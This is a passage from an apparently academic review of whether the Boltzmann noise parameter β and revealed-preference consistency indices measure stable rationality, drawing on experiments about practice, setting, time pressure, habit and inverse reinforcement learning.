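Bruder and colleagues tested each person in an ordinary laboratory and, through a headset, in a virtual café and a virtual casino. They fitted β and a discount rate, which describes how quickly a sum loses value as the wait for it grows. The discount rate barely changed between settings, with an ICC of 0.91. The ICC of β was 0.34, and its group average was 0.42 in the laboratory, 0.45 in the casino and 0.58 in the café. At these averages, an offer that someone picked 80% of the time in the laboratory would be picked 87% of the time in the café.

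People's impatience was the same in every setting, and only the noise in their choices changed. This helps anyone trying to infer preferences, because impatience is the preference they need to estimate. But it is evidence against reading β as a measure of the person, since none of the participants had a gambling problem and being in a virtual café should not make people more rational.

Bruder and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which uses response times, but it did not produce a steadier measure. The ICC was 0.42 for the threshold, which represents caution, and only 0.11 for the parameter that sets how strongly a difference in value speeds up the accumulation of evidence. When they split single sessions into odd and even choices, most of the model's parameters agreed well between the two halves, though the speed parameter in the casino did not. They suspect that mood, tiredness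 and motivation differed between days.

### Practice

In the original robot task, reward and punishment sensitivity almost tripled between the first day and the second session three days later, then levelled off. The ICCs were still 0.87 and 0.96. Zorowitz and colleagues' model gives each session its own average, so a rise that everyone shares doesn't lower the reliability estimate.

Suppose three people have βs of 1, 2 and 3 on the first day and 3, 6 and 9 on the second. The correlation between the days is 1, but the stricter kind of ICC that Mkrtchian and colleagues use, which requires the scores themselves to agree, is only 0.24. A β of 3 belongs to the most consistent person on the first day and the least consistent on the second, so the number means little unless we know how much practice the person has had.

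Zorowitz and colleagues think the players had figured out the task's structure. Each block contained four types of robot, and every type that needed repair had a matching type that did not. A player who noticed this could work out some answers by elimination. Accuracy rose from 85% on the first day to nearly perfect, and players became faster, which fits this explanation.

The researchers then redesigned the task. New players saw 24 types of robot instead of 8, for 8 to 12 rounds each instead of 30. Batches no longer had to include one of every type, so elimination no longer helped. Sensitivity rose much less with practice than in the original task. Accuracy was 21 percentage points lower, and average reward sensitivity was lower by about 16 on the model's scale. Because the new task was harder, the lower sensitivity is not evidence that the second group was less rational.

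β rose with practice in other tasks too. It went up over the runs of the medicine game, and both the reward sensitivity in the four-armed bandit and the β for gambles were higher in the second session. In the medicine game, a single run also became more representative of a player's other runs until about the seventh, after which it stayed level. A researcher who wants β to describe a person should probably throw away the first session, as Zorowitz and colleagues in effect recommend when they suggest a trial session before the real measurements begin.

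### From one task to another

A trait should also show up in more than one task. Someone with a high β for robots should have a fairly high one for gambles, or at least rank high among the other players. (The raw numbers can't carry over, because β depends on the units of reward.)

The retest studies don't settle whether a person's parameter is stable across tasks. Schaaf and colleagues gave each person only one of their two tasks. Mkrtchian and colleagues warn that models of this kind are often specific to their context, and cite a 2022 paper by Maria Eckstein and others, *The Interpretation of Computational Model Parameters Depends on the Context*.

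The retest figures limit how strongly β in one task can correlate with β in another. Two imperfect measures of the same trait can have a correlation no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the four-armed bandit and the gambles, that is √(0.52 × 0.80), or about 0.64. Even if both scores reflected a single trait, a player's rank in one task would only moderately predict her rank in the other. A correlation below 0.64 would suggest that the two βs partly measure different things.

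### What the noise consists of

β summarises every departure from the model's predictions, whatever caused it. One possible cause is noise in learning: the player updates her estimates inaccurately but then always picks the option that she thinks is better. Another is noise in choosing, which is what the Boltzmann formula describes.

Suppose one machine is better by 1. The first player's running estimate of the gap is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. She always follows her estimate and picks the better machine 84% of the time. The second player knows the gap exactly but chooses noisily, with a β of 1.67, and so does the same. A researcher who assumes that all noise arises in choosing will estimate a β of 1.67 for both players.

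If the researcher interrupts the game and asks each player to choose again immediately, the first repeats her answer every time, because her estimate hasn't changed. The second repeats hers 73% of the time, although both players have the same β. The first player's mistakes also come in runs, since each new estimate starts from the old one. Telling her the true payouts would correct her mistakes, but it wouldn't help the second player, who already knows them.

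In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) looked for a third source of apparent noise: regular responses to details that the model leaves out, such as a swimmer driving to a farther lake because her sister lives there.

Sixty-five participants played more than 150 short games, each with two new slot machines. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, so they controlled what a player knew about the machines before her first free choice. Without telling the players, they ran every game twice, several minutes apart, with the same four plays and the same payouts.

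Suppose a player picks the machine with the lower average payout in 20% of games. If these choices are due to independent random noise, her choices in the two versions of a game will differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. If she is instead responding to something in the game, such as a poor payout on the most recent play, she will choose the same machine in both versions every time. Participants' choices sometimes differed between versions, but less often than pure chance would produce.

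Wang and Wilson then fitted a model that separates noise caused by what the player saw in the game from other noise. They estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a regular response to the game. The remaining 86% is an upper bound on true randomness, because some of it may have causes outside the game, such as a passing mood. Noise in learning would also count as random, since a player who sees the same payouts again could misjudge them differently the second time. Repeating games therefore doesn't separate learning noise from choice noise.

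Predictions of repeat agreement based on β will therefore be somewhat too low. The usual formula, p² + (1 − p)², treats every departure from the better option as independent random error, but at least a seventh of the variability in this task was not random error of this kind.

The same experiment also gives a reason not to treat a low β as a defect. Players had either one free choice in a game or six, and their first free choice was more variable when they had six. Trying the machine that looks worse is useful only if the player has turns left in which to use what she learns, so players appear to choose more randomly when randomness is useful. The regular and random parts of the variability grew in roughly the same proportion. A researcher who fits one β to all the games will miss the difference between the two kinds of game, and one who uses β to compare two people will rate the one who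 explores more as less consistent.

### Time to think

The best evidence that β measures something real about decision-making comes from an experiment that varied how long people had to decide. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people puzzles made of black and white circles. Players had to set three circles to black or white so that they matched each of six surrounding patterns in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. After 90 ten-second practice trials, players did 285 trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long each would last.

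β rose with the time available, roughly in a straight line against its logarithm. Each doubling of the time therefore added about the same amount to β, and the extra correct answers became fewer as players approached a perfect score. This is what one would expect if β measures limited effort, as in the information-cost reading. It is also hard to explain if β is only a fixed feature of a person, because the same people had different βs from one trial to the next.

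That reading also predicts that people without time to think fall back on a default instead of choosing uniformly at random, and the experiment supports this. Rushed players leaned towards answers that they gave often in general, including the one that was most often right and the two simplest, all black and all white. A model with these default tendencies described rushed players better than the plain Boltzmann formula that most inverse reinforcement learning uses, with an average error of 0.035 bits compared with 0.050.

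With only three durations, several other rising curves would probably fit about as well as a logarithm. To deal with the ambiguity between β and the rewards, Ortega and Stocker assumed that a player's preferences over the answers stayed the same whatever the time limit, which is reasonable when each puzzle has one right answer. They also set β to 1 at one second for every player, so the results show how each player's β changes with more time but can't show whether one player is more rational than another.

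β almost tripled in three days of one task and differed by 38% between a laboratory and a virtual café, even though nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the participants or sell them anything. This makes β more convincing as a measure of the conditions under which someone chooses than as a measure of the person. An experimenter who wants to show that habit, wording or manipulation lowers β needs a comparison group with the same practice, setting and time to think. Otherwise, changes of this size will be mistaken for an effect.

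## Comparison with direct tests of consistent choice

Economists can test whether a person's choices are coherent by checking whether any stable preference could explain them, without assuming a reward function or a noise distribution. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she must like the first more, because she could have bought the other and had money left for something extra.

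Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. The next week apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each week she spent 10 on her basket, and the other would have cost 8. Her first purchase therefore shows that she prefers the basket with more pears, but her second shows that she prefers the one with more apples, so no stable preference for fruit could produce both purchases.

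The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out conflicts like this one, including longer ones that run through several baskets. If a chain of purchases shows that A is at least as good as B, the person must never buy B when A would have cost less. By Afriat's theorem, a record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when the person could have been maximising some utility function in which more of a good is always better. A researcher can therefore look for cycles in the purchases without having to find the function. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) states and proves the theorem in a general form.

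GARP is hard to satisfy. None of the participants in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, a brain-imaging study, satisfied it, but the median participant had 59 violations, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people who chose at random. Economists therefore also need to measure how far someone is from satisfying GARP.

### Scores for incoherence

According to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), the most common measure is arguably Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost-efficiency index. It relaxes the test by counting a purchase as evidence that the person prefers it to another basket only if that other basket would have cost less than some fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the highest e that removes every conflict, so it is 1 for someone who satisfies GARP. In the fruit example, each rejected basket would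 have cost 80% of the money spent, so the index is 0.8.

Two other indices measure the same conflict in different ways. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of a person's choices that jointly satisfy GARP, which is 50% here. The money-pump index is the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting their conflicting choices. Here, a trader could buy each fruit basket for 8 in the week when it is cheap and sell it to her for 10 in the other week, earning 4 of the 20 she spends, or 20%.

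All three indices measure coherence without a reward scale. Afriat's index, for example, expresses the conflict between choices as a share of the money spent, which avoids the ambiguity between β and the reward gap.

However, whether a shopper makes the same choice again at the same prices has no direct effect on the indices. Suppose apples and pears both cost 1, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys ten apples one week and ten pears the next. The baskets cost the same, so she may be indifferent between them, and there is no violation. She could choose between them by tossing a coin every week at these prices and still have an index of 1. The first shopper's index would stay at 0.8 even if she made the same purchase whenever the same prices recurred.

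A high index also does not show that the choices serve the person well. Someone who always spends half her budget on each of two goods has an index of 1, even if she adopted this rule only to avoid thinking about what she wants.

Like β, the indices depend on the options the researcher offers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, simulated people who spent their budgets at random. The simulated people's average Afriat index was 0.64 with the budgets from one experiment and 0.85 with the budgets of real supermarket customers. A score of 0.85 would therefore be well above chance in the experiment but about what random choice produces in the supermarket.

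*Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* (Dembo, 2019, preliminary draft) shows that if a person's choices contain any random error, the probability that they satisfy GARP approaches zero as the number of choices grows. Dembo also argues that a few outliers can distort Afriat's index and that the Houtman–Maks index underestimates how often people make mistakes.

### A less stable person with the same score or a higher one

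Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, found at least 70 empirical papers that use Afriat's index. Most of them take an index of 0.8 to mean that a person wastes 20% of her income, and he objects to this. The interpretation seems to work in the fruit example, where buying each basket at the other week's prices would save 20%, but only because the example is symmetrical. In one of Echenique's examples, the index is also 0.8, but the same swap saves 35%, because one basket would have cost 80% of the money spent and the other only 50%. The index depends on the smaller of the two savings, since removing one side of the conflict is enough to break the cycle.

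He also argues that the index can rank people wrongly. In his example, Alice and Bob each have two selves that would each spend 90% of the budget on a different good. Over ten periods, Alice follows the same self nine times, while Bob alternates. Most people would call Alice more consistent, but both have an index of 0.8, because her single lapse conflicts with her other choices as severely as Bob's choices conflict with one another.

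The Houtman–Maks index does distinguish Alice from Bob, since nine of her choices are consistent with one another but only five of his are. Repeat agreement would rank Bob as more consistent, because prices in the example alternate in step with his selves. He therefore always buys the same basket at the same prices, while Alice once departs from her usual choice.

In another example, the less stable person has the higher index. Two shoppers each have two selves, and the two selves buy entirely different goods from each other. Each of the first shopper's selves divides its money equally between two goods, while each of the second's spends 90% on one good and 10% on another. Echenique measures instability by the straight-line distance between the two selves' budget shares, which is 1 for the first shopper and 1.28 for the second. At the prices in his example, the second shopper has an index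 of 0.48 and the first 0.42. This result depends on how one measures distance, a choice that Echenique concedes is arbitrary. If one adds the absolute differences in budget shares instead, the two shoppers are equally unstable. Alice and Bob are the better example, because Alice's selves have the same tastes as Bob's and differ only in how often each takes charge.

One of the two main defences of the index comes from Dziewulski (2020). *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* shows that the index is equivalent to a just-noticeable difference, which is how dissimilar two options must be before a person can tell them apart. On this reading, the fruit buyer's preferences may be stable, but she is bad at distinguishing similar baskets.

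Polisson and Quah interpret the index as a measure of overspending. An index of 0.9 means that under some utility function, a consumer never overspent by much more than 10% for the satisfaction she got, and that no utility function keeps her overspending below 10% on every purchase. They reject the idea that a consumer is irrational if she could save money by swapping baskets between dates. A family that buys extra food for a festival, when prices are high, could save money by holding the feast on an ordinary day, but its choices are not irrational.

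Both defences give the index a clear meaning, but neither resolves the objection about Alice and Bob. Polisson and Quah read the index as a description of a person's worst purchase under the most favourable utility function, and Alice's and Bob's worst purchases are equally bad. A β fitted to known rewards reflects the average loss. If the researcher took Alice's usual tastes as the true rewards, Alice's β would be higher than Bob's.

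### Both measures for the same people

A person's β and her index can be compared directly if she makes enough choices. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, did this with data from four studies in which people divided a budget between two accounts. Each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out, and the prices changed from round to round. The researchers fitted a logit model to each person's choices, with parameters for her attitude to risk and a noise parameter σ:

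P(choice) ∝ exp(U / (S·σ))

Here U is the utility of the choice and S is the standard deviation of utility across the available options, so 1/σ plays the role of β. Differences in risk aversion can look like differences in consistency, a problem that also affected the gambles in the retest studies. Dividing by S reduces this problem. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi calculate that it removes about 75% of the variation in σ that comes from the curvature of utility alone.

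People whose choices came closer to satisfying GARP had markedly lower σ. The relationship held when the researchers estimated σ from one half of a person's choices and the GARP score from the other, so it was not merely a result of using the same choices for both measures. Estimates of σ from odd-numbered and even-numbered choices had a correlation of 0.75. σ, the counterpart of β in these studies, therefore measures coherence to some extent.

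σ also measures how poorly the assumed type of utility function fits a person's choices. The researchers divided each person's departure from the model into two amounts of money, the cost of her incoherence and the extra cost of forcing her choices into that type of function. Both amounts predicted σ. The second did so even among people with no detected GARP violations, so a perfectly coherent person can have a high σ because the model doesn't suit her.

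For example, suppose someone always spends 80% of her budget on the left-hand account, whatever the prices. Her choices satisfy GARP. But the model treats the two accounts alike because they are equally likely to pay out, so her preference for the left-hand one can only be counted as noise. The same is true of the swimmer's preference for the farther lake, where she goes to see her sister.

In the most demanding test, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi estimated how σ depended on the two amounts in three of the studies, then used the result to predict σ in the fourth, which had a representative sample. The two amounts together accounted for 82% of the variation in σ, but incoherence, the less important of the two, accounted for 33% alone. A low β is therefore weak evidence of incoherence unless the researcher also tests the choices directly. The problem may well be worse in IRL, where the reward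 function is often a weighted sum of a few features that the researcher chose.

### Shoppers in an experiment and in the supermarket

If coherence were a general trait, people who show it in one setting should also show it in another. Chen and colleagues obtained two years of purchase records for frequent customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, and 1,055 of these customers also took part in an experiment. In each of 22 decisions, the customers divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that one account, chosen at random, would pay out. To score coherence in the supermarket data, the researchers treated each month's purchases of meat and vegetables as one choice.

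The average Afriat index was 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the supermarket, but the rank correlation between people's two scores was −0.01. The Houtman–Maks, money-pump and minimum-cost indices gave similar results.

Another 302 customers did three laboratory-style tasks: the same risk task, dividing money with a stranger, and spending a budget on ham and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues also fitted a utility model to each person's choices and recorded how well it fitted. They suggest treating this fit as a measure of noise.

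| Settings compared | People | Correlation of Afriat's index | Correlation of model fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk task and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Risk and sharing tasks | 302 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Risk and food tasks | 302 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Sharing and food tasks | 302 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated, except for the Afriat indices in the sharing and food tasks, whose correlation was low by Chen and colleagues' scale. Some of the similarity may come from people using the same rules of thumb in different tasks. People who tended to pick middling allocations in the risk task when prices were similar were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the sharing task.

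One explanation for the lack of correlation with the supermarket scores is that those scores are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues had to construct each shopper's budget from monthly averages. A test that reshuffled people's choices distinguished 77% of people from random choosers in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Supermarket scores from one pair of years also had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from another pair.

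Noise alone probably can't explain the result, though. Suppose both scores measured a single trait, with a reliability of 0.15 for the supermarket score and 0.41 for the risk score (its correlation with the sharing task). The expected correlation between the scores would be about 0.25, which a sample of 1,055 people is large enough to detect easily.

Customers also leaned more towards vegetables in spring, so someone whose tastes change this way every year could look inconsistent in a two-year record. Practice seems to improve consistency only in the setting where people practise. Customers who shopped more often had higher consistency scores in the supermarket but not significantly higher ones in the experiment. Within the experiment, scores rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

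These results weaken the case for the calibration reward, which works only if a person's β is the same in an assigned task as in her own choices. Chen and colleagues didn't fit β, but neither coherence nor model fit carried over from the experiment to weekly grocery shopping.

### Whether mistakes cluster where options are close

The Boltzmann model also predicts that people make mistakes mostly between options of nearly equal worth. Perception generally works this way. For example, people who compare two weights by hand make more mistakes the closer the weights are. Thurstone's theory of comparative judgement came out of this kind of research on perception, and Dziewulski's just-noticeable difference is a similar idea with a sharper cut-off. But choosing between two policies or two meals may involve other kinds of mistake.

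*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction with opinion polls in Israel. Participants first said how they would ideally divide a public budget among areas such as ministries. In one poll, 84 participants then compared ten pairs of budgets. One budget in each pair was random, and the other was the same budget moved between 10% and 90% of the way towards the participant's ideal. Anyone who likes a budget more as it approaches her ideal should prefer the moved budget, and the choice should get easier as the move gets larger.

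Participants chose the budget closer to the ideal in 88% of their answers. They did so 77% of the time for the smallest move, as one would expect if close options are harder to compare, but the rate did not clearly rise with size among the larger moves. If the reward gap is proportional to the size of the move, a β that gives 77% for a move of 10% predicts 92% for a move of 20%, 98% for 30% and 99.8% for 50%. Participants averaged about 89% over the larger moves.

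Amster and colleagues also checked how many participants would be fully consistent if close calls didn't count. Disregarding mistakes between budgets that differed by up to 20% raised the number from 40 to 50 out of 84. In a second poll, one budget was closer to the ideal in at least one area and no further away in any other. There the same allowance raised the number only from 66 to 69 out of 87. They conclude that the mistakes were "not primarily driven by the closeness of the alternatives" and that a constant error rate describes them better. Other polls tested specific formulas for the distance between budgets. Allowing for close calls made people's choices fit some of these formulas much better but left most of the inconsistencies unexplained.

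The constant error rate may partly reflect differences between people. In the first poll, 40 participants made no mistakes and 23 made one each, so the remaining 21 made at least 42 mistakes between them. Some of these 21 may have answered carelessly throughout. Each poll included two attention checks, but a person who answers at random has a one in four chance of passing both. If a fifth of the participants answered at random, they would add ten percentage points to the error rate at every gap, even if everyone else followed the Boltzmann formula exactly. Ten answers per person are too few to distinguish some people answering at random from everyone making occasional mistakes.

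Dembo assumes that a person makes their true choice most of the time and a random one otherwise, with a constant error rate. She applied this model to 47 people from an earlier experiment with investment choices and estimated error rates between 5% and 14.5% for most of them. Her estimates show how large the error rate would have to be if it were constant, but they don't test whether it is.

If lapses of this kind are common, β will depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who picks the worse option 11% of the time, however much the options differ in reward, has a β of 2.1 if the researcher asks about options that differ by 1, but only 0.42 if they differ by 5. She therefore looks less rational on the easier questions. The frequency of her mistakes also doesn't indicate how strongly she prefers one option to another, but the Boltzmann model uses that frequency to infer the size of the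 reward gap.

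## Experiments on habit and repetition

Habit concentrates a person's choices on one option, whereas careless answering scatters them. Habit here means repetition that does not depend on the options' current value. A commuter with a strong habit, for example, will take the old road tomorrow almost regardless of how good the new one is.

### A repetition term in the formula

To model repetition, psychologists add a second term to the Boltzmann formula. With two options,

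P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·Δr − φ·(C(A) − C(B)))]

C(A) is the choice trace of A, a running record of how often the person has picked it lately, and φ is the habit weight. After each choice, the trace of the chosen option moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the other trace moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. If the fraction is 1, only the last choice counts. If it is 0.4, three As in a row raise the trace of A from 0 to 0.78, and a single B then lowers it to 0.47 and raises the trace of B to 0.4. Payouts don't affect the traces. A positive φ makes the person repeat her choices, and a negative φ makes her alternate.

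After a long run of A choices, the difference between the traces is close to 1, so habit adds about φ to the log-odds of A. Suppose that β is 1, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and the habit weight φ is 2. If the habit favours A, the log-odds of A are 1 + 2 = 3. A researcher who leaves out the habit term attributes all of this to the reward gap and reports a β of 3. If the habit favours B, the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, and the fitted β is also −1. Many researchers don't allow negative values of β, in which case the estimate is 0.

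| Habit (true β is 1 in every row) | Picks A, the better option | Fitted β without a habit term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1 |
| Always favours A | 95% | 3 |
| Always favours B | 27% | −1, or 0 if negative values are barred |
| Favours A in half the choices and B in the other half | 61% | 0.45 |
| Favours whichever option she picked last | 85% | 1.7 |

Her sensitivity to reward is the same in all five rows. In the last row, 92% of her choices match her previous choice, although a β of 1.7 would imply only 75%.

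A learner that assumes the correct β of 1 and infers the rewards does no better. It estimates that A's reward is 3 higher than B's in the second row and that B's is 1 higher than A's in the third.

A habit biases these estimates in the same way as Ortega and Braun's default, except that the choice trace changes with every choice.

If the rewards are known, a researcher can separate β from habit by varying the difference in reward between the two options. For example, if β is 1 and habit lowers the log-odds of choosing A by 2, the log-odds are −1 when A's reward is higher by 1 and 2 when it is higher by 4. The increase in log-odds per unit of reward gives β, and the log-odds when the rewards are equal, −2, give the effect of habit.

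### Repetition and one-sided learning

People may also repeat a choice because they learn more from good news about it than from bad news, and so keep overrating it. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tried to distinguish this bias from perseveration. In their online experiment, 143 people chose between paired symbols that won or lost 10 points. They saw only the outcome of their own choice in one half, and both outcomes in the other.

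The researchers compared six models. One was the standard learning model, and one had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Two had a repetition term, based on either the last choice or a longer trace of past choices, and two combined a repetition term with separate learning rates.

When the model had no repetition term, players seemed to learn more from outcomes that supported their choices. This asymmetry disappeared when the model included the longer trace of past choices, but not when it included only the last choice. In simulations, players who repeated choices out of habit seemed to learn asymmetrically if the model had no repetition term, and asymmetric learners seemed to be acting out of habit if it had only a repetition term.

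Fitting the combined model doesn't always reveal perseveration. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed data from 16 people in an earlier experiment on risk, asymmetric learning remained but the habit weight was almost zero.

The article compares the learning rates across models, but not β. It shows that β and φ were uncorrelated across players and that the fitting method could recover both from simulated choices. However, the recovery test was easy because the simulated players made 960 choices per session and the real ones only 96.

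### Pursuing an avatar that seldom smiles

In *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, Sugawara and Katahira (2022) asked 148 people to choose repeatedly between two avatars they had rated about equally attractive, and to make the avatars like them as much as possible. In some pairs, the avatar a person picked first then smiled only 10% of the time, while the other smiled 50% of the time, so repeating the first choice brought fewer smiles. In other pairs, the first pick smiled 90% of the time.

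Sixty-eight people chose the unfriendly avatar more than half the time, and 80% of the time on average. If a smile is worth 1 and the researcher knows each avatar's chance of smiling, choosing the unfriendly avatar 80% of the time corresponds to a β of −3.5. That value would be misleading for anyone who never tried the other avatar and so couldn't know that it smiled more.

The study compared the standard model with models that added asymmetric learning, perseveration or both. For the 68 pursuers, the two models with perseveration fitted much better than the others. For the remaining 80 people, the models did not differ significantly.

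The researchers compared the two groups' β only in the model with both additions. The pursuers had a higher habit weight, as expected, but they also had a lower β, so the repetition term didn't remove the difference in β. The pursuers even had a lower β in the pairs where the first pick smiled 90% of the time, although they chose that avatar at least as often as the others (90% against 84%). When a person repeats a choice that is usually rewarded, both the repetition term and β can explain the behavior, so β accounts for only part of it.

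Simulations of the task show that a strong habit can make β hard to infer from choices. With a habit weight of 1, no combination of β and asymmetric learning made simulated players choose the unfriendly avatar more than half the time. With a habit weight above 6, they chose it more than 70% of the time at every β from 0 to 10, so their choices hardly depended on β.

### Biases towards one hand

The tendency to repeat choices isn't always more common than the tendency to alternate. In *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024) reanalysed the choices of two groups of 47 and 22 people who learned whether to press a left or a right button for each of several pictures. The researchers compared 72 models that combined different kinds of learning, or none, with a constant preference for one hand and a tendency to repeat or alternate recent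 presses.

At least one of these biases improved the fit for 87% of the participants. In the researchers' preferred model, 46 of the 69 people tended to alternate hands and the other 23 tended to repeat. The task may have encouraged alternation, because a perfect player would have switched hands on two thirds of the trials.

Colas and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring these biases by simulating players with the fitted biases and then estimating their parameters with and without the bias terms. Among simulated good learners in the two groups, the correlation between true and estimated temperature was 0.67 and 0.70 with the terms and 0.66 and 0.69 without them. Omitting the terms affected the learning rate estimates more, and their correlation with the true values fell from 0.76 to 0.29 in the larger group.

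This is the best evidence here that a researcher can sometimes ignore such biases and still rank people by β. But a correlation is unaffected if everyone's β changes in the same way. The better button was on the left as often as on the right, as in the fourth row of the table, where a preference for one side more than halves the fitted β.

### A change in β or a change in bias

When behaviour changes between two conditions, a researcher can let either β or the bias differ between them and see which model fits better. Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues did this in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022), with 60 people who learned when to press a button. Pressing in response to six of twelve figures won money, and pressing in response to the other six lost money. Not pressing had no consequences. In five blocks, the experimenters withheld all feedback.

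Players told the figures apart better in these blocks. Compared with the trials just before, correct presses fell by 8 percentage points, but wrong presses fell by 15. The players seem to have become more sensitive to what they had learned, which would mean a higher β.

A weaker urge to press can produce the same pattern. Suppose pressing is worth 1 for a good figure and −1 for a bad one, β is 1.5, and a general urge to press adds 1.5 to the log-odds. The player presses for 95% of good figures and 50% of bad ones. If the urge falls to 0.5, these rates drop to 88% and 27%, and her share of correct answers rises from 73% to 81%. A researcher who leaves out the urge will estimate that β rose from 0.98 to 1.42, although it stayed at 1.5.

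Kurtenbach and colleagues compared four models, in which the temperature, the bias, both or neither could change when feedback stopped. The model in which only the bias could change fitted best, while the one in which only the temperature could change fitted worst, behind even the model with no changes, after a penalty for extra parameters. When both could change, the bias clearly fell but the temperature did not change significantly (p = 0.10). The researchers fixed the learning rate in advance, but found the same pattern with a wide range of other rates.

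An urge to press differs from a habit of choosing a particular option, but the same comparison works for habit if φ replaces the bias.

### Predicting a person's policy

An alternative is to change what the person chooses between. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that she makes a noisy choice among policies, which then govern all her actions. The probability of a policy π is

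P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that she can expect from following it.

In one example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. She takes route A four days in a row. At β = 1, the standard model gives route B a probability of exp(5)/[exp(4) + exp(5) + exp(1)], or 72%, on the fifth day, the same as on the first.

Fitting β to the four days doesn't solve the problem, because the best fit, about 0.27, still makes route B the most likely choice at 48%. No value of β makes the second-best option the most likely, as with the diner who always orders the middle dish. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary between situations, but that can't help here for the same reason.

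In Laidlaw and Dragan's model, a policy for this walk consists of three probabilities, a, b and c, one for each route. Before the first day, each policy has weight exp(4a + 5b + c). Taking route A for four days multiplies this weight by a⁴, which favours policies that take A often. The weighted average of a over all policies is the predicted probability of route A. It rises from 35% before the first day to 52% after one trip and 73% after four, so the model then predicts route A.

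The change matters even more for inferring preferences. Suppose a learner knows that one of routes A and B is worth 5 and the other 4, but not which is which. In the standard model, four trips by route A multiply the odds that A is better by 55. In the policy model, repeated choices no longer count as separate pieces of evidence, because someone who has settled on a route will keep taking it even if it is second best. The same four trips therefore multiply the odds by only 1.8.

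Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The task was to predict a player's next action in three kitchens. The standard Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of them. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other players, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

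They also trained artificial partners on each model and paired them with a simulated player that imitated people. Partners trained on the policy model did better than those trained on the standard one. But partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so the advantage may not have come from adapting to individual habits.

The rewards were known in all these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but leave that to future work.

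### Routines as single choices

A habit may also consist of a whole routine. A taxi driver who knows the way to her workplace may reach a nearby address by driving to work first and continuing from there. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model such a person as using the Boltzmann formula to choose among single steps and routines. The learner receives only the steps as data, so it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of steps and routines that could have produced them.

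One experiment simulated a taxi driver on a small grid, where the driver lost a point for entering some squares but not others. After five trips, a learner that allowed for routines, but was not told which ones the driver used, gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55. The standard learner gave it less than 0.03. In another version, where the first learner was given the routines, the probability that the standard learner gave the true reward function kept falling as it observed more trips.

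Cundy and Filan also used real data from Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The routines in their model were ways of reaching frequently visited pages, such as the one on the United States. The model had to pick a player's target from two equally distant candidates, and adding routines raised its average accuracy from 62% to 66%.

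The best-fitting model had about 150 routines, with a β of 0.4 for choosing what to do next and 3 for carrying out a routine. In the model without routines, changing β hardly affected the fit. A single β would therefore have given little information about these players, who were apparently erratic in choosing a plan but fairly reliable in following it. The method is hard to extend to everyday life because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

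Some laboratory evidence suggests that people treat sequences of actions as units. Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, had 29 students choose rockets that took them to aliens with varying rewards. Models in which the students learned the value of a whole sequence fitted the data better than models with a value for each action. But the second action was always to press the space bar, so there was little reason to value it separately.

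### When repetition is sensible

Repetition can be a good policy because deciding takes effort. Colas and colleagues suggest that repeating or alternating actions is a low-effort rule for people who are uncertain or poorly motivated. For example, a commuter whose usual road is only a minute slower than a new one may be right not to think about the choice.

She may also like what is familiar. In the avatar experiment, the pursuers rated the unfriendly avatar as more attractive after the task than before. Across all participants, the change in an avatar's rating depended on how often a person had chosen it, not on how often it had smiled. Sugawara and Katahira conclude that perseveration came first and the liking followed. But they collected ratings only before and after the task, so growing attraction may have helped sustain the pursuit.

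The formula can't separate the effect of habit from that of reward. With β = 1, a habit weight of 2 has the same effect on choices as an extra 2 units of reward for the familiar option.

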